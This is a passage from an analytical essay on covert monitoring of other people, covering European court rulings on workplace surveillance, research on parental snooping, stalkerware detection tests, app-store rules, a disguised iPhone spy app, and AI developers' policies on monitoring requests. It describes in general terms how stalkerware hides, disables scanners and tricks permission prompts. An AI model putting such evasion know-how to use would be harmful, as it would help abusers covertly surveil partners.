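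The obvious reply to all these tests is the enforcement claim that a reviewer can see when a notice is missing but not whether someone agreed freely. Levy and Schneier concede that a website very likely cannot tell when someone logs in under threat of violence. They also think access to another person's data should not be covert, and they recommend visible icons and records of who has looked at what, though they say these measures would not solve the problem.

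The reply is decisive against using free refusal as a rule for software, but much weaker against the other tests. A reviewer can check whether an app shares a precise position or only a city, whether access expires, whether the monitored person can end it, and whom the app notifies when she does. An app store could require some of these features, as well as a persistent notification, without knowing anything about the couple.

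Such rules would reduce what a controlling boyfriend could learn from an approved app, but they would not show whether his girlfriend was free to refuse it. Someone would have to ask her that in a place and on a device he was not monitoring.

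## When covert monitoring has a defensible purpose

Most people would think a support worker is right to arrange to speak to a woman without her boyfriend's knowledge. Some people defend secret monitoring in a similar way. An employer who wants to know who is stealing, a mother who fears that an adult is grooming her daughter, and the owner of a stolen bag who wants to follow it can each say that a warning would defeat the purpose. That reason isn't enough by itself, because a jealous boyfriend can give it too. The defensible cases also involve a specific suspicion, limits on what the monitoring covers and how long it lasts, and a check by someone other than whoever is doing the monitoring.

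### Notice at work: Bărbulescu v. Romania

Courts have worked out much of this in disputes between employers and employees. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. The court has decided two important cases on monitoring at work, one for the employee and one against.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. Company rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring of messages. In July 2007 the company circulated a notice saying that it had a duty to "supervise and monitor" employees' work. From 5 to 13 July it recorded his messages as he sent them. When it first summoned him to explain, he replied that he had used the account only for work. Fifty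 minutes after that summons, the company gave him a 45-page transcript of messages to and from his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had not adequately protected Bărbulescu. The vote was eleven to six, according to the Court's press release, *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). The company's notice was inadequate because it didn't say how far the monitoring would go or that his employer might read the content of his messages. It may also have come too late. He signed it sometime between 3 and 13 July, and the judges held that notice had to come before the monitoring began.

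The judgment lists six questions for national courts to consider:

1. Did the employer tell the employee clearly, and in advance, that it might monitor communications?
2. How intrusive was the monitoring? Reading messages is worse than counting them, and it also matters how long the monitoring lasted and how many people saw the results.
3. Did the employer have legitimate reasons? It needs stronger ones to read content.
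4. Could a less intrusive method have worked?
5. What happened to the employee as a result, and did the employer use the results for its stated aim?
6. Were there adequate safeguards, especially against reading messages without advance notice?

The Romanian courts mentioned risks to the company's computers and trade secrets, but nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu created any such risk. The courts also did not properly examine whether the company needed to read his messages. The company already had charts comparing his internet use with his colleagues', which might have been enough for a conversation about wasted time.

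### Hidden cameras: López Ribalda v. Spain

Two years later the court accepted monitoring that was much more deliberately secret. A supermarket near Barcelona had recorded losses of about €82,000 between February and June 2009. On 15 June the manager installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits, and hidden ones above the checkouts. He told the staff only about the visible cameras, although Spanish law required the company to tell people before filming them. Within days the hidden cameras recorded employees stealing goods or helping others steal them. The company dismissed fourteen people, and five of them complained to Strasbourg.

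In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the judges applied the same six questions to video surveillance and found no violation, by fourteen votes to three. They treated notice as one factor among several, but said that the other safeguards matter more without it and that only an overriding need to protect significant interests can justify omitting it.

The surveillance met that standard for several reasons. The losses were large and gave reason to suspect several people acting together, so telling any one member of staff might have warned the thieves. The hidden cameras covered only the checkouts, where customers could already see the cashiers. The company stopped filming after ten days, once it had identified those responsible. Only the manager, the company's lawyer and a union representative watched the recordings before the employees heard about them, and the company used the recordings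 only to find and discipline the thieves. The judges added that "the slightest suspicion" of theft would not justify hidden cameras.

The two cases came out differently mainly because the supermarket had evidence of serious wrongdoing and filmed people serving customers, while Bărbulescu's employer read intimate messages without showing why it had to. The Spanish courts had also weighed these matters carefully, which the Romanian courts had not. Their reasoning mattered because the Strasbourg judges were reviewing how national courts had protected employees, not approving hidden cameras in general. The length of the monitoring can't explain the different outcomes, since the Romanian company recorded messages for nine days.

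A delivery company could use the same reasoning if parcels kept disappearing from one depot. It might be able to justify a hidden camera over the loading bay for two weeks, but it would have a much weaker case for secretly reading the drivers' messages, even if it thought the thieves were planning the thefts by text.

The three dissenting judges thought the supermarket should have gone to the police. They argued that a visible warning would have been enough to stop further thefts, and that finding out who had committed the earlier ones was a job for the authorities. The blog Employment Law Worldview calls this somewhat naive, since the police would probably have been slow to respond and would then have recommended covert cameras themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the dissenters' argument that a third party should verify the employer's reasonable suspicion before filming,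 so that nobody could invent the justification after seeing the footage. The union representative's review didn't provide this check because it came after the recordings were made.

### The British conditions for employers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that employers are unlikely to be able to justify covert monitoring in most usual circumstances. For the exceptions, the ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* sets conditions that include the following:

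- Senior management authorises the monitoring, after a written assessment of the risks to people's privacy.
- The employer has grounds to suspect crime or gross misconduct, and telling workers would make it harder to prevent or detect.
- The monitoring targets evidence of that conduct, runs for a set period that is as short as possible, and stops when the investigation ends.
- It stays out of places such as toilets and changing rooms, and in most circumstances does not capture private communications such as personal emails.
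- Few people take part, and the employer destroys unrelated information unless it reveals something that no employer could reasonably ignore.

The supermarket had not fixed an end date, so it would not have met the third condition. The ICO also wants employers to state in their policies the circumstances in which covert monitoring might take place. Workers then know the rule but not when it will be applied, which is the kind of secrecy that Kant's publicity test permits.

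These conditions don't fully meet the dissenters' objection, because senior managers work for the employer who wants to watch. They also don't include a general duty to tell workers afterwards, although an employer may have to disclose what it collected if a worker asks for her data.

The guidance doesn't apply to people recording for purely household reasons, but it does cover a family that routinely monitors a visiting nanny or gardener. A father who secretly films the nanny therefore has to consider all of these conditions, but they don't apply if he secretly reads his daughter's messages.

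### Parents who fear grooming or suicide

Suppose a mother sees a message on her fourteen-year-old daughter's phone in which an unknown man asks for a photograph and tells the girl to delete the conversation. If the mother says she will read the messages, her daughter may warn him, perhaps because she believes they are in a relationship and wants to protect him. He could then move the conversation elsewhere or close his account, and the police might lose evidence.

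A mother may monitor her daughter covertly because she is worried about suicide, rather than to catch anyone. She may fear that her daughter is telling a friend online about suicidal thoughts she denies at home, and that warning her about the monitoring would make her hide them better.

Both arguments are stronger for a brief secret look than for an app that runs for months. Once the mother knows the danger is real, she has to involve the police, a doctor or someone else who can help, which will probably reveal that she looked. If she already believes her daughter is in immediate danger, she should get help at once, because secret monitoring would only delay it.

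Devorah Heitner, who writes about children and technology, takes a similar position in Your Teen Magazine. She advises against secret monitoring, but accepts that parents of a teenager in crisis may have to access the child's devices once they have exhausted other resources. She also wants them to tell the teenager that they have looked. A parent who hasn't said so will find it hard to discuss what she found without revealing the search.

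Research on families gives little support for routine secret monitoring. *"Snooping" as a Distinct Parental Monitoring Strategy* (Hawk, Becht and Branje, 2015) compared snooping with two open strategies: asking teenagers questions and setting rules about what they must tell their parents. Parents snooped less often than they used either open strategy, but snooping was a stronger sign of problems in the teenager and the family.

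*Within-Family Dyadic Patterns of Parental Monitoring and Adolescent Information Management* (Rote and Smetana, 2018) followed 174 families, with teenagers nearly 16 on average, for a year. It grouped pairs of parents and teenagers by how they sought, shared or withheld information. The groups differed especially in how much the teenagers volunteered and how much the parents snooped. In the group it called intrusive, mothers knew less about their children over time and the teenagers became more depressed, after controlling for earlier levels. Fathers and teenagers in the covert group had more negative interactions over time.

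The finding about mothers' knowledge weakens the case for routine snooping, since parents snoop to learn more. One explanation is that parents learn most from what teenagers choose to tell them. *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* describes voluntary disclosure as a better predictor of parents' knowledge than the questions they ask. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* reports the same, and adds that questioning can make things worse for teenagers who already get on badly with their parents. Being open therefore doesn't require questioning a child every evening. The Swedish research also found that parents often overestimate how much they know, so a mother who suspects she is missing something may well be right.

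None of this shows that snooping caused the problems, because parents may snoop when they already sense that something is wrong. The studies also didn't look separately at families facing grooming or a risk of suicide, so although they are fairly good evidence against habitual secret monitoring, they are weak evidence about what to do in an emergency.

Secrecy also tends to fail in practice. Skyler Hawk told Nautilus that covert spying is unlikely to stay covert for long, since most children understand the technology better than their parents do. A teenager who finds a tracking app can leave her phone in a locker and go out without it, and her parents would be falsely reassured by the phone's location.

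### How a child's age changes the answer

A parent of a ten-year-old has little to gain from hiding a location app. Conflict over tracking is less common before the teenage years, when children need more supervision and expect less privacy, according to Scientific American's *How GPS Tracking of Teens 24/7 Impacts Parent-Child Relationships*. The FTC's order against Retina-X lets parents hide an app's icon only if the child is under 13, so it permits secrecy at the age when most parents probably need it least. Older teenagers have more reason to object to monitoring and more to lose from it, but may also face dangers that they won't discuss with their parents.

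Evidence on the effects of tracking at different ages is limited. *Digital location tracking* (Burnell, Andrade and colleagues, 2023) covered 729 adolescents with an average age of 15, about half of whose families used location tracking. Among older teenagers, and among those who reported less positive parenting, tracking was associated with more behaviour problems and cannabis use, but these results were not statistically significant after correction. *Tracking Teens*, a study of 525 Dutch parents and their children aged 11 to 18, found no link between tracking and the children's well-being. Most of the children considered tracking legitimate, though less so for location than for schoolwork or money. Parents who did more tracking scored higher on factors associated with control and fear, so their own anxiety may explain some of the monitoring.

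Some parental tracking appears to be secret. Scientific American reports that 14% of the parents in Burnell's study said they used an app to track their child, while the child said they weren't being tracked. The magazine concludes that these children didn't know about the tracking, although some may have forgotten or misunderstood the question.

Teenagers seem to accept monitoring more readily when they have some say in it. The Oxford Internet Institute's page *Dr Ekaterina Hertog* describes seven focus groups in which young people were more accepting of location apps than of tools that monitor their online activity, particularly when all family members could see one another's locations. The Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) cites a University of Wisconsin study in which teenagers who felt they had a voice in the family's digital rules reported more trust in their parents.

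The psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley told Scientific American that parents could compromise by telling a teenager that they can track her phone, but will look only in an emergency or if they have reason to think she isn't where she said she would be. The mother in the grooming example could have made a similar agreement about messages when she bought the phone. She could then have read them without warning her daughter that day, and her daughter would already have known that this might happen. Such an agreement resembles the ICO's advice to employers and seems better than either a hidden app or a promise never to look.

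### Hiding from someone who is watching

A woman whose husband checks her phone may need to hide things from him. Some organisations have offered safety apps that look like something ordinary and might let her call for help or send her location to her sister. These apps use disguise, as much stalkerware does. Many domestic-violence websites also have a button that quickly replaces the page with a harmless one.

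The disguise serves a different purpose, because the app reports on the woman who chose to use it. Her husband doesn't know about the app, but it shares no information about him. Everyone it monitors knows about it, so it isn't covert in the sense that matters for stalkerware, and it doesn't meet the Coalition's definition. A rule against any false name or icon would still prohibit it, and Apple's ban on hidden features might cause trouble for a developer who did not explain the disguise to Apple's reviewers.

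One way to judge a covert app is to ask who learns something new about whom. Stalkerware tells a boyfriend where his girlfriend goes, whereas a disguised safety app lets her decide who knows where she is. She can't rely on the disguise if he has already put stalkerware on the same phone, because he may be able to see her using the app.

Keeping a record of threats is usually just as easy to defend. If she saves the messages her husband has sent her, she keeps only what he chose to tell her. If she secretly records him threatening her in the kitchen, she is monitoring him for a few minutes, but he is speaking to her and she has an obvious reason to want proof. Some American states, unlike federal law, require everyone in a conversation to consent to being recorded, so she should get legal advice before relying on a recording.

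A recorder left in his car is different because it would capture conversations she has no part in. A tracker that tells her when he is nearby is also different. She may have an excellent reason to want that warning, but she would be watching him secretly, and an abuser could describe his own tracking in the same words. In some countries, a court can order an offender to wear a tag that alerts the victim when he approaches. He knows about the tag, and a judge has examined the reasons for it. She gets the warning, and nobody has to take her word or his about who is in danger, but this helps only if she can get the order in time.

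### Stolen property and alerts about trackers

Small Bluetooth trackers, such as Apple's AirTag, bring the interests of theft victims and stalking victims into conflict. A tracker in a bag sends out a signal that nearby phones pick up, and the owner sees the bag's location on a map. A man can also slip a tracker into his girlfriend's coat. To protect her, her phone can warn her that someone else's tracker is moving with her. But a thief who takes a bag with a tracker in it can get the same warning and throw the tracker away.

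Apple and Google proposed a shared standard for these alerts in 2023 and began supporting it on iPhones and Android phones in May 2024. Before that, a tracker that worked with one company's phones was more likely to go undetected by the other's. A person who gets an alert can make the tracker play a sound, see its identifying details and find instructions for disabling it.

The standard makes no exception for stolen goods. A phone can't distinguish a thief carrying a stolen bag from a victim carrying a tracker that an abuser planted, so it warns both. The bag's owner still has some chance of recovering it, because the warning appears only after the phone has detected the tracker travelling with it for a period of time. She can use that time to pass the location to the police.

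Tile, another maker of trackers, tried the opposite approach in 2023. Its anti-theft mode hid a tracker from the company's own scanning feature. To use it, owners had to prove their identity and accept a $1 million penalty if a court convicted them of using the device for stalking. These conditions might deter a stranger, but a woman stalked by her former husband usually knows who he is already and needs to find out that there is a tracker in her car. If she never finds it, she can't report him for it, and he won't have to pay the penalty.

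Apple and Google's choice therefore seems right, because a stalking victim's safety matters more than recovering a stolen bag. The alert also reaches the person travelling with the tracker, whoever owns the thing it is hidden in. In the Nizhny Novgorod case, the mother might never have seen a notice on the child's phone. If the father had put a tracker in the child's backpack instead, the mother's own phone might have warned her.

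### What the defensible cases share

The table compares five cases in which one person watches another. It leaves out the safety app, which needs no such justification.

| Case | Specific suspicion | Time and scope | Review by someone else | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket cameras | Large, repeated losses | Ten days, checkouts only | Union representative and courts, afterwards | Yes, before the dismissals |
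| Bărbulescu's messages | No serious risk shown | Nine days, all messages | Courts, afterwards | Yes, before the dismissal |
| Mother who fears grooming | A message from an unknown adult | Brief, if she stops once she knows | Police or a doctor, if she involves them | Only if she tells her daughter |
| Tracker in a stolen bag | The theft | Until recovery, location only | Police, if the owner reports it | Probably, through the alert |
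| Boyfriend's hidden app | Jealousy | No limit, most of her phone | None | None |

Bărbulescu's case shows that a short operation with prompt disclosure can still be wrong if there was too little reason to read so much. The mother's justification is strong at first but weakens the longer she watches without telling anyone, and little of it would remain after six months of reading every message her daughter sends.

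The four conditions in the table don't carry equal weight, because anyone can claim a suspicion or promise to stop soon. The boyfriend may believe that a late text message proves an affair. Even if he is right, infidelity is not a crime in most Western countries, and his girlfriend is an adult, so he has no parental responsibility for her. He could also ask her about it or leave her without reading her messages.

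Outside review is the hardest condition for him to fake, because he would have to explain his plan to someone who could say no. The accepted cases also meet this condition least well. A judge reviewed the supermarket's reasons only after it had dismissed people, and a frightened mother may have nobody to ask at midnight. In an emergency, the best she can do may be to tell another responsible adult as soon as possible and let that person question whether she still needs to look.

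## Whether covertness can be detected, and whether banning it works

A rule against hidden monitoring works only if somebody can tell that an app is hidden. A researcher who installs the app herself can usually tell by looking at the screen, but it is much harder for a woman whose boyfriend installed it while she was asleep, because she has to rely on a scanner that may not recognise it. Makers can also get around a ban. When Google banned hidden monitoring from its store, some removed the worst functions from their store apps but kept offering them elsewhere.

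### How often scanners find stalkerware

The best recent evidence on scanners comes from a September 2025 test that AV-Comparatives ran with the EFF, using 17 popular stalkerware apps and 13 well-known Android security products. The testers used an ordinary Samsung phone running Android 15, bought the most expensive licence for each stalkerware app, and granted every permission it requested. To make the phone look as it would to a victim, they also hid the app's icon and cleared traces of the installation if the vendor suggested it.

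They then tested the security products one at a time, running up to three scans with each. An app counted as detected if the product showed the user a clear warning. The strictest settings detected no apps that an ordinary full scan had missed.

| Apps detected, out of 17 | Rate | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | Malwarebytes |
| 16 | 94% | Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky, McAfee |
| 15 | 88% | Avast, Avira, F-Secure |
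| 14 | 82% | Norton, Sophos |
| 11 | 65% | G Data |
| 10 | 59% | Trend Micro |
| 9 | 53% | Google Play Protect |

The EFF calls this a marked improvement on AV-Comparatives' 2021 test, in which G Data caught everything and the next best product caught 80–85%. G Data came third from last in 2025, so a buyer who chose it because of the earlier test would have been badly protected by then.

With only 17 apps, each app accounts for about six percentage points of a scanner's detection rate, so the differences near the top of the table mean little. A scanner that recognised 90% of all stalkerware apps would still have about a one in six chance of catching all 17 (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). The apps were also popular, and security companies have the most reason to know about popular apps, so detection of obscure ones is probably worse.

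AV-Comparatives reports no false-alarm rates, so a product that flagged every family locator could have scored as well as one that flagged only stalkerware. Malwarebytes uses a broad category that doesn't require an app to hide, which should catch more apps, but this test can't show whether that is why Malwarebytes came first.

Google Play Protect's low score of 53% matters most, because it is the default scanner on so many Android phones. The EFF finds the score unsurprising, since some stalkerware comes with instructions for disabling Play Protect. The testers followed the vendors' instructions, so the score may partly reflect how easily someone installing stalkerware can turn Play Protect off, as well as how much stalkerware Google can recognise. One of the stalkerware apps also stopped Norton's product from working properly.

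Even when products detected stalkerware correctly, most showed only a general alert such as "Threat detected". Only a few used words like "spyware" or explained that the app could spy on the user. Most also recommended immediate removal, and only Kaspersky's displayed a warning that this might have consequences. A woman could therefore delete the app without learning that her boyfriend had used it to read her messages.

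### Recognising an app and noticing that it hides

A scanner can detect a hidden app without detecting that it is hidden. Many scanners compare an app's code, or the servers it contacts, with records of known products, which works equally well on an app with a visible icon and an accurate name.

The comparison of parental control apps by Maier and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much disguise matters to a scanner. The researchers installed each app and used the phone for about half an hour to see which apps used a false name. They also found that Play Protect flagged 13 of the 20 sideloaded apps. Combining their two lists shows that it flagged 11 of the 17 apps with a disguised name and two of the three without one. Those rates are almost the same, but three apps are too few to prove anything.

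People who looked for disguise could thus see it easily, but it apparently made no difference to the scanner. This is encouraging for a store, which can pay people to look, but less so for the girlfriend, who doesn't know there is anything to look for.

Maier and colleagues checked the sideloaded apps against public indicators, which are also records of known products, in this case internet addresses linked to stalkerware. A match is good evidence of which product is on the phone, but it doesn't show whether this copy is hidden, or whether a mother or a jealous boyfriend is using it. The stricter set of indicators matched eight of the 20 apps, but it doesn't separate dual-use apps from stalkerware, and it also matched four apps that were then on Google Play.

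A missing match is even weaker evidence. The broader set matched twice as many of the sideloaded apps as the stricter set, and Play Protect had failed to flag three of the eight apps in the stricter set.

Antivirus engines disagree in much the same way. Jadhav and colleagues checked their large collection of stalkerware samples on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines. Almost every sample it could analyse was flagged by at least one engine, but on average only 29% of engines flagged a given sample, with a range of 1% to 85%.

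That average is far below the rates in the AV-Comparatives test, but the two figures measure different things. VirusTotal includes many engines that nobody would choose to protect a phone, and the collection contains old and obscure apps as well as popular ones. Companies also classify such apps differently. The low average is therefore better evidence that companies disagree than that a good scanner would perform poorly on a woman's own phone.

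### What a clean scan shows

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that her boyfriend has put stalkerware on her phone. She runs a scan and it finds nothing. How much this should reassure her depends on the scanner's detection rate:

chance of stalkerware after a clean scan = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance she started with and d is the detection rate. If the scanner finds 16 of 17 apps, the chance falls from 30% to about 2.5%. If it finds nine of 17, the chance falls only to about 17%, and she still has good reason to worry.

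The formula assumes that the scanner raises no false alarms and that her boyfriend used an app like the ones in the test. If he chose an app because scanners miss it, the true detection rate is much lower. AV-Comparatives doesn't name the apps it tested, partly so that abusers can't look up which scanners miss the app they prefer.

The calculation also leaves out shared accounts, family locators and Bluetooth trackers. Someone helping her therefore shouldn't treat a clean scan as proof that nobody is monitoring her, especially if he keeps mentioning things he shouldn't know.

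### What changes to Android did and did not stop

Google can also make hiding harder by changing Android itself, which affects sideloaded apps as well as those in its store. Android 10 let users limit an app's location access to when they are using it, and Android 11 let them grant a permission for one use only. Android 12 and later show an icon whenever an app uses the microphone or camera.

Jadhav and colleagues examined whether changes like these had reduced what stalkerware can do. They could analyse 8,421 of the samples in their collection, which came from 3,143 distinct apps, and 91% of the samples could track location. They found many signs that makers had reacted to the changes but little sign that the apps had lost any capability. For example, Android 11 narrowed the permission apps need to read phone numbers, yet 136 of the 335 samples built for Android 11 or later still recorded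 who called whom.

The main reason is that the boyfriend himself grants the permissions during installation. Many apps came with instructions on which permissions to grant and which protections to turn off. Across 21 versions of one app, the functions hardly changed from one version of Android to the next, but the instructions grew longer. Another 765 samples, 9% of the collection, were installation guides, which Play Protect did not flag because they requested no permissions.

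At least one case weakens the argument that a reviewer can check whether an app hides. The app displayed the icon that Android required, then explained to the installer how to remove it. A reviewer who looked only at the app's default behaviour would have seen the icon, but a woman whose boyfriend had followed those instructions would not.

The study is less informative about recent versions of Android. The samples end in December 2022, and only 44 of them targeted Android 12 or 13. The researchers did their work before Android 14 and expect later changes to have a significant effect, especially the stricter controls on sideloaded apps that use accessibility services. These services let an app read the screen and press buttons for a disabled user, and 600 of the samples used them to capture what was on the screen. Google can't simply abolish the services, because people who are blind or can't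 use their hands depend on them.

It is not yet clear how much the stricter controls have helped. Maier and colleagues note that Google began restricting sideloaded apps' access to these services in Android 13, but that users can still grant it by hand, which again leaves the decision to the person installing the app. On Android 15, AV-Comparatives could still install and set up all 17 stalkerware apps it tested, but it doesn't report how many of their functions worked.

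### How makers responded to Google's store rules

*Catch Me If You Scan* (2025), a University of Cambridge study by Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings, followed four families of monitoring apps from 2012 to 2025. The researchers gathered 82 versions from Google Play, the makers' own websites and other sources, prioritizing versions released just before and after a change in Google's rules or in Android. They read the code and ran the apps on test phones.

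Makers who sold outside the store mostly ignored its rules. In 2018 Google restricted which store apps could read text messages and call logs, but the sideloaded versions could still read both. Their makers also kept building for old versions of Android for years, which let the apps avoid some newer privacy limits.

Makers who wanted to stay in the store adapted, though not always as Google intended. One anti-theft app left Google Play in 2019 and returned in October 2023 with fewer functions, while its maker kept offering fuller versions on its own website. The store version took a photograph with the phone's camera only after someone failed to unlock the phone, which might catch a thief, but the sideloaded version could take one secretly on a remote command.

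The maker of a remote camera app split its product in two. The part for the person watching stayed in Google Play, and the part for the watched phone had to be sideloaded. Google's reviewers could examine the first part and find nothing hidden, because it ran on the phone of the person who had chosen to install it. But versions released after 2020 linked to the sideloaded part, which broke Google's rule against directing users to non-compliant apps.

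Others complied in form only. A child-safety app kept the restricted permissions until December 2019, eleven months after Google's deadline, and its notification icon was invisible. The same maker's more powerful sideloaded app showed a persistent notification, but its title was so generic that most people would take it for part of the phone's system. A girlfriend would not have learned from either notification that someone was watching her. A rule that requires a notification therefore also has to specify what the notification must say and that it must be visible. Google's requirement for a unique and clearly identifying icon is an attempt to do this.

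The fourth family had never been in Google Play. Its maker had openly marketed it for spying on partners, then renamed it in 2024 to suggest parental control. The researchers found that the renamed app looked and worked the same as before.

Vijay and colleagues also found that Google enforced its rules inconsistently. The child-safety app added Google's monitoring flag in June 2023, which they describe as nearly three years late, and the store versions of the anti-theft and camera apps never had it. The delay was probably shorter, because Google's October 2020 text did not yet mention the flag. The other two makers might argue that their store apps didn't need it, since one was meant to protect the owner's phone and the other ran on the watcher's phone.

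The researchers conclude that store policies displace abusive functions without eliminating them. That fairly describes these four families, but the researchers chose the anti-theft app because it had left the store and come back, and the camera app because of its split design, so the study can't show how common such responses are. For ethical reasons, they bought no apps or subscriptions, so they could examine some paid functions only in the code.

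Their results also show that a missing detection is sometimes correct. On VirusTotal, an average of 32 out of 66 engines flagged the product marketed for spying on partners, two flagged the child-safety app, and none flagged the current store version of the anti-theft app. The maker had removed the most intrusive functions from that version, so the engines may have been right not to flag it. But customers could still get those functions from the maker's website, and the store version's clean result is not evidence about the version sold there.

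### A disguised app in Apple's store

Apple reviews every app before it appears in the App Store, yet in 2026 a disguised surveillance app stayed there for about six months. The Italian digital-rights group Osservatorio Nessuno found it and named it UltraMob. According to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026), the group attributes the app to Robco, an Italian company, and believes Robco published it under another company's name.

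UltraMob was not consumer stalkerware. Engadget's *A spyware app was reportedly on the App Store for six months* describes Robco as a company that seems to sell to Italian government clients, so the app would fall outside the Coalition's definition. The case is still a useful test of whether a careful reviewer can notice disguise.

The app, MySupport, offered to check mobile coverage and call quality. It passed Apple's checks because these functions were lawful, according to Punto Informatico's *UltraMob*. The surveillance functions stayed inactive until the user entered a code for a "Pro" version, and the researchers think the operators gave the code only to people they wanted to watch. The app could then use the microphone, follow the phone's location and copy photographs and contacts. On iPhones without Apple's August update, it could also read WhatsApp chats.

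MySupport got past iPhone protections that depend on the user's awareness. The iPhone asks before an app uses the microphone, but MySupport got the target's permission by presenting the request as part of an audio test. The iPhone also shows an indicator while the microphone is on. Freedom Bunker's *Apple Approved A Spy App That Stopped Recording* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, the makers designed the app so that its targets would be unlikely to see the indicator.

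Apple removed the app on 7 October after the researchers reported it, according to Infobae's *Un 'spyware' italiano estuvo disponible en la App Store* (2026). Engadget puts the removal in September, but the later date is more likely because the researchers' timeline shows they contacted Apple on 1 October. Outside estimates put downloads below 5,000, and the researchers found no confirmed victims.

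Apple confirmed that the app contained hidden code that could collect data without disclosing what it was doing. Apple therefore objected to the concealment, and it would have been hard to object to the types of data alone. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, an Amnesty International investigator who helped report the app, told the news site 404 Media that there is no very clear line between the data that some invasive but legitimate apps collect and the data a spyware operator may want. Freedom Bunker reproduces his remarks.

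BGR's *This Malware App Was On The iOS App Store* reports that Apple rejected more than 22,000 submissions in 2025 for undisclosed functions, though not all of those apps were malicious. Nobody knows how many apps with undisclosed functions Apple missed, so the figure doesn't give a detection rate.

A maker of consumer stalkerware would find UltraMob's approach harder to copy. Robco's operators could keep the hidden functions secret because they needed to activate them only for a few chosen targets. A company selling to jealous partners has to let thousands of strangers know that its app can hide, and any of them might be a journalist or an investigator, as Bryan Fleming of pcTattletale discovered. The UltraMob case shows that a reviewer can miss a disguise that is dormant during review, but a widely sold stalkerware app probably wouldn't last as long in Apple's store.

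### Whether the bans reduce monitoring

None of these studies measured how many people are being monitored, so they can't show whether the bans have reduced the number. Security companies' counts, which each cover only that company's customers, conflict. Vijay and colleagues cite Avast's report of a 239% rise in encounters with mobile stalkerware between 2020 and 2023, whereas AV-Comparatives mentions detection reports that declined after a peak in 2020.

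The EFF reports that there now seem to be fewer distinct stalkerware products. It suggests that attention from regulators may be one cause, and that cheap Bluetooth trackers may be taking some of the market. If the trackers are the main cause, some abusers have just changed tools. When a woman's boyfriend replaces the app on her phone with a tracker in her car, the tracker can't read her messages, but it still shows him where she is.

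Displacement can also be useful in itself. A man who could have installed a hidden app from Google Play in a jealous moment now has to find a vendor's website, pay for a subscription and click through Android's warnings. Some men will give up, although nobody has measured how many. The determined ones will carry on, and they are probably more dangerous on average. Google can act against them only through the phone itself, so Vijay and colleagues, like Privacy International, recommend alerts that nobody can dismiss, for example when an app hides its icon while using the phone's location.

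The ban on disguise has also made disguise more informative. A monitoring app with a false name has probably come from outside the store, and someone took some trouble to install it. Visible notices, however, are now weaker evidence that the maker, or the person who installed the app, meant to be open, because makers have to include them to stay in the store, whatever their customers want the app for.

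## What AI developers' rules say about secretly monitoring another person

A man who wants to monitor his girlfriend may not need a monitoring app if an AI agent will do it for him. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, accounts or devices to carry out tasks for a user. He could ask one to check her location every hour through an account they share, or to go through her messages and list the people she writes to. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google all restrict such uses. Their rules mostly depend on whether the monitored person agreed, and contain much less about whether she knew.

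### How an agent differs from a scanner

An antivirus scanner examines software already on a phone, with no information about why someone put it there. An AI agent receives the request before any monitoring happens, usually in the requester's own words. If the boyfriend writes "don't let her find out", the agent has evidence of secrecy that a scanner couldn't get from an app's code. If the agent would also be doing the monitoring, it can prevent it by refusing, whereas a scanner usually warns about it afterwards.

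However, the agent on the boyfriend's laptop takes instructions from him and may never have any contact with his girlfriend, whereas a scanner on her phone is meant to protect whoever uses the phone.

The assistant can also rarely check what the user tells it. The name on an account may suggest whose phone it is, but parents often set up a child's phone in their own name, and some controlling partners do the same with their partner's phone. A man who says he is worried about his ten-year-old son may want to monitor a thirty-year-old woman. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that when another company builds an app on OpenAI's models, the assistant can't even know whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

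An agent may even lose information it once had. OpenAI shortens long ChatGPT conversations by dropping older material. If the boyfriend said on Monday that he suspected an affair, the assistant might no longer have that message when he asks about a location on Friday.

### OpenAI: authorization and stated intent

OpenAI has separate rules for its customers and its models. Customers have to follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) or risk losing access. The version that takes effect on 20 November 2026 forbids attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including monitoring or profiling their private or sensitive information "without their authorization". The rule doesn't mention secrecy, so the boyfriend breaks it if he monitors the girlfriend without her authorization, whether or not she knows.

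The woman with epilepsy who wants her husband to be able to find her has authorized him, so OpenAI's privacy clause would not stop him, although Google Play bans apps dedicated to this kind of tracking. The clause is less clear about parents, because it doesn't expressly allow them to monitor their children or specify whether a mother can give authorization for her ten-year-old. Presumably she can, but a fifteen-year-old who objects would be a harder case.

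The same policies also limit employers, even when they monitor workers openly. A company may not use OpenAI's services to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also may not use them to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review.

The Model Spec focuses on what the user asks for. One of its rules, which neither users nor developers can override, forbids the assistant to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. What counts as private depends partly on context. For example, the assistant should give a user the phone number of the mayor's office, but not her personal mobile number. The rule would probably cover a request for a former girlfriend's current address, whether or not the user wanted to keep his search secret.

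Secrecy can matter more under the rule on illicit behaviour. The assistant should refuse when a user indicates illicit intent, even if it would give someone else the same information. In OpenAI's example, the assistant should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre if a user simply asks for it, but refuse if the user says he is building the bomb and needs to buy enough explosives. By the same reasoning, it could explain how location sharing works to someone who is curious, but should refuse a man who says he wants to track his girlfriend illegally without her knowledge. His wish for secrecy would count as evidence of his intent.

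If the user's intent is unclear, the assistant should typically assume the best and help. It should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. Asking whether the person to be monitored has consented is not quite the same, but it comes close if the answer determines whether the user gets help. A user who wanted the help would probably say that the person had agreed anyway.

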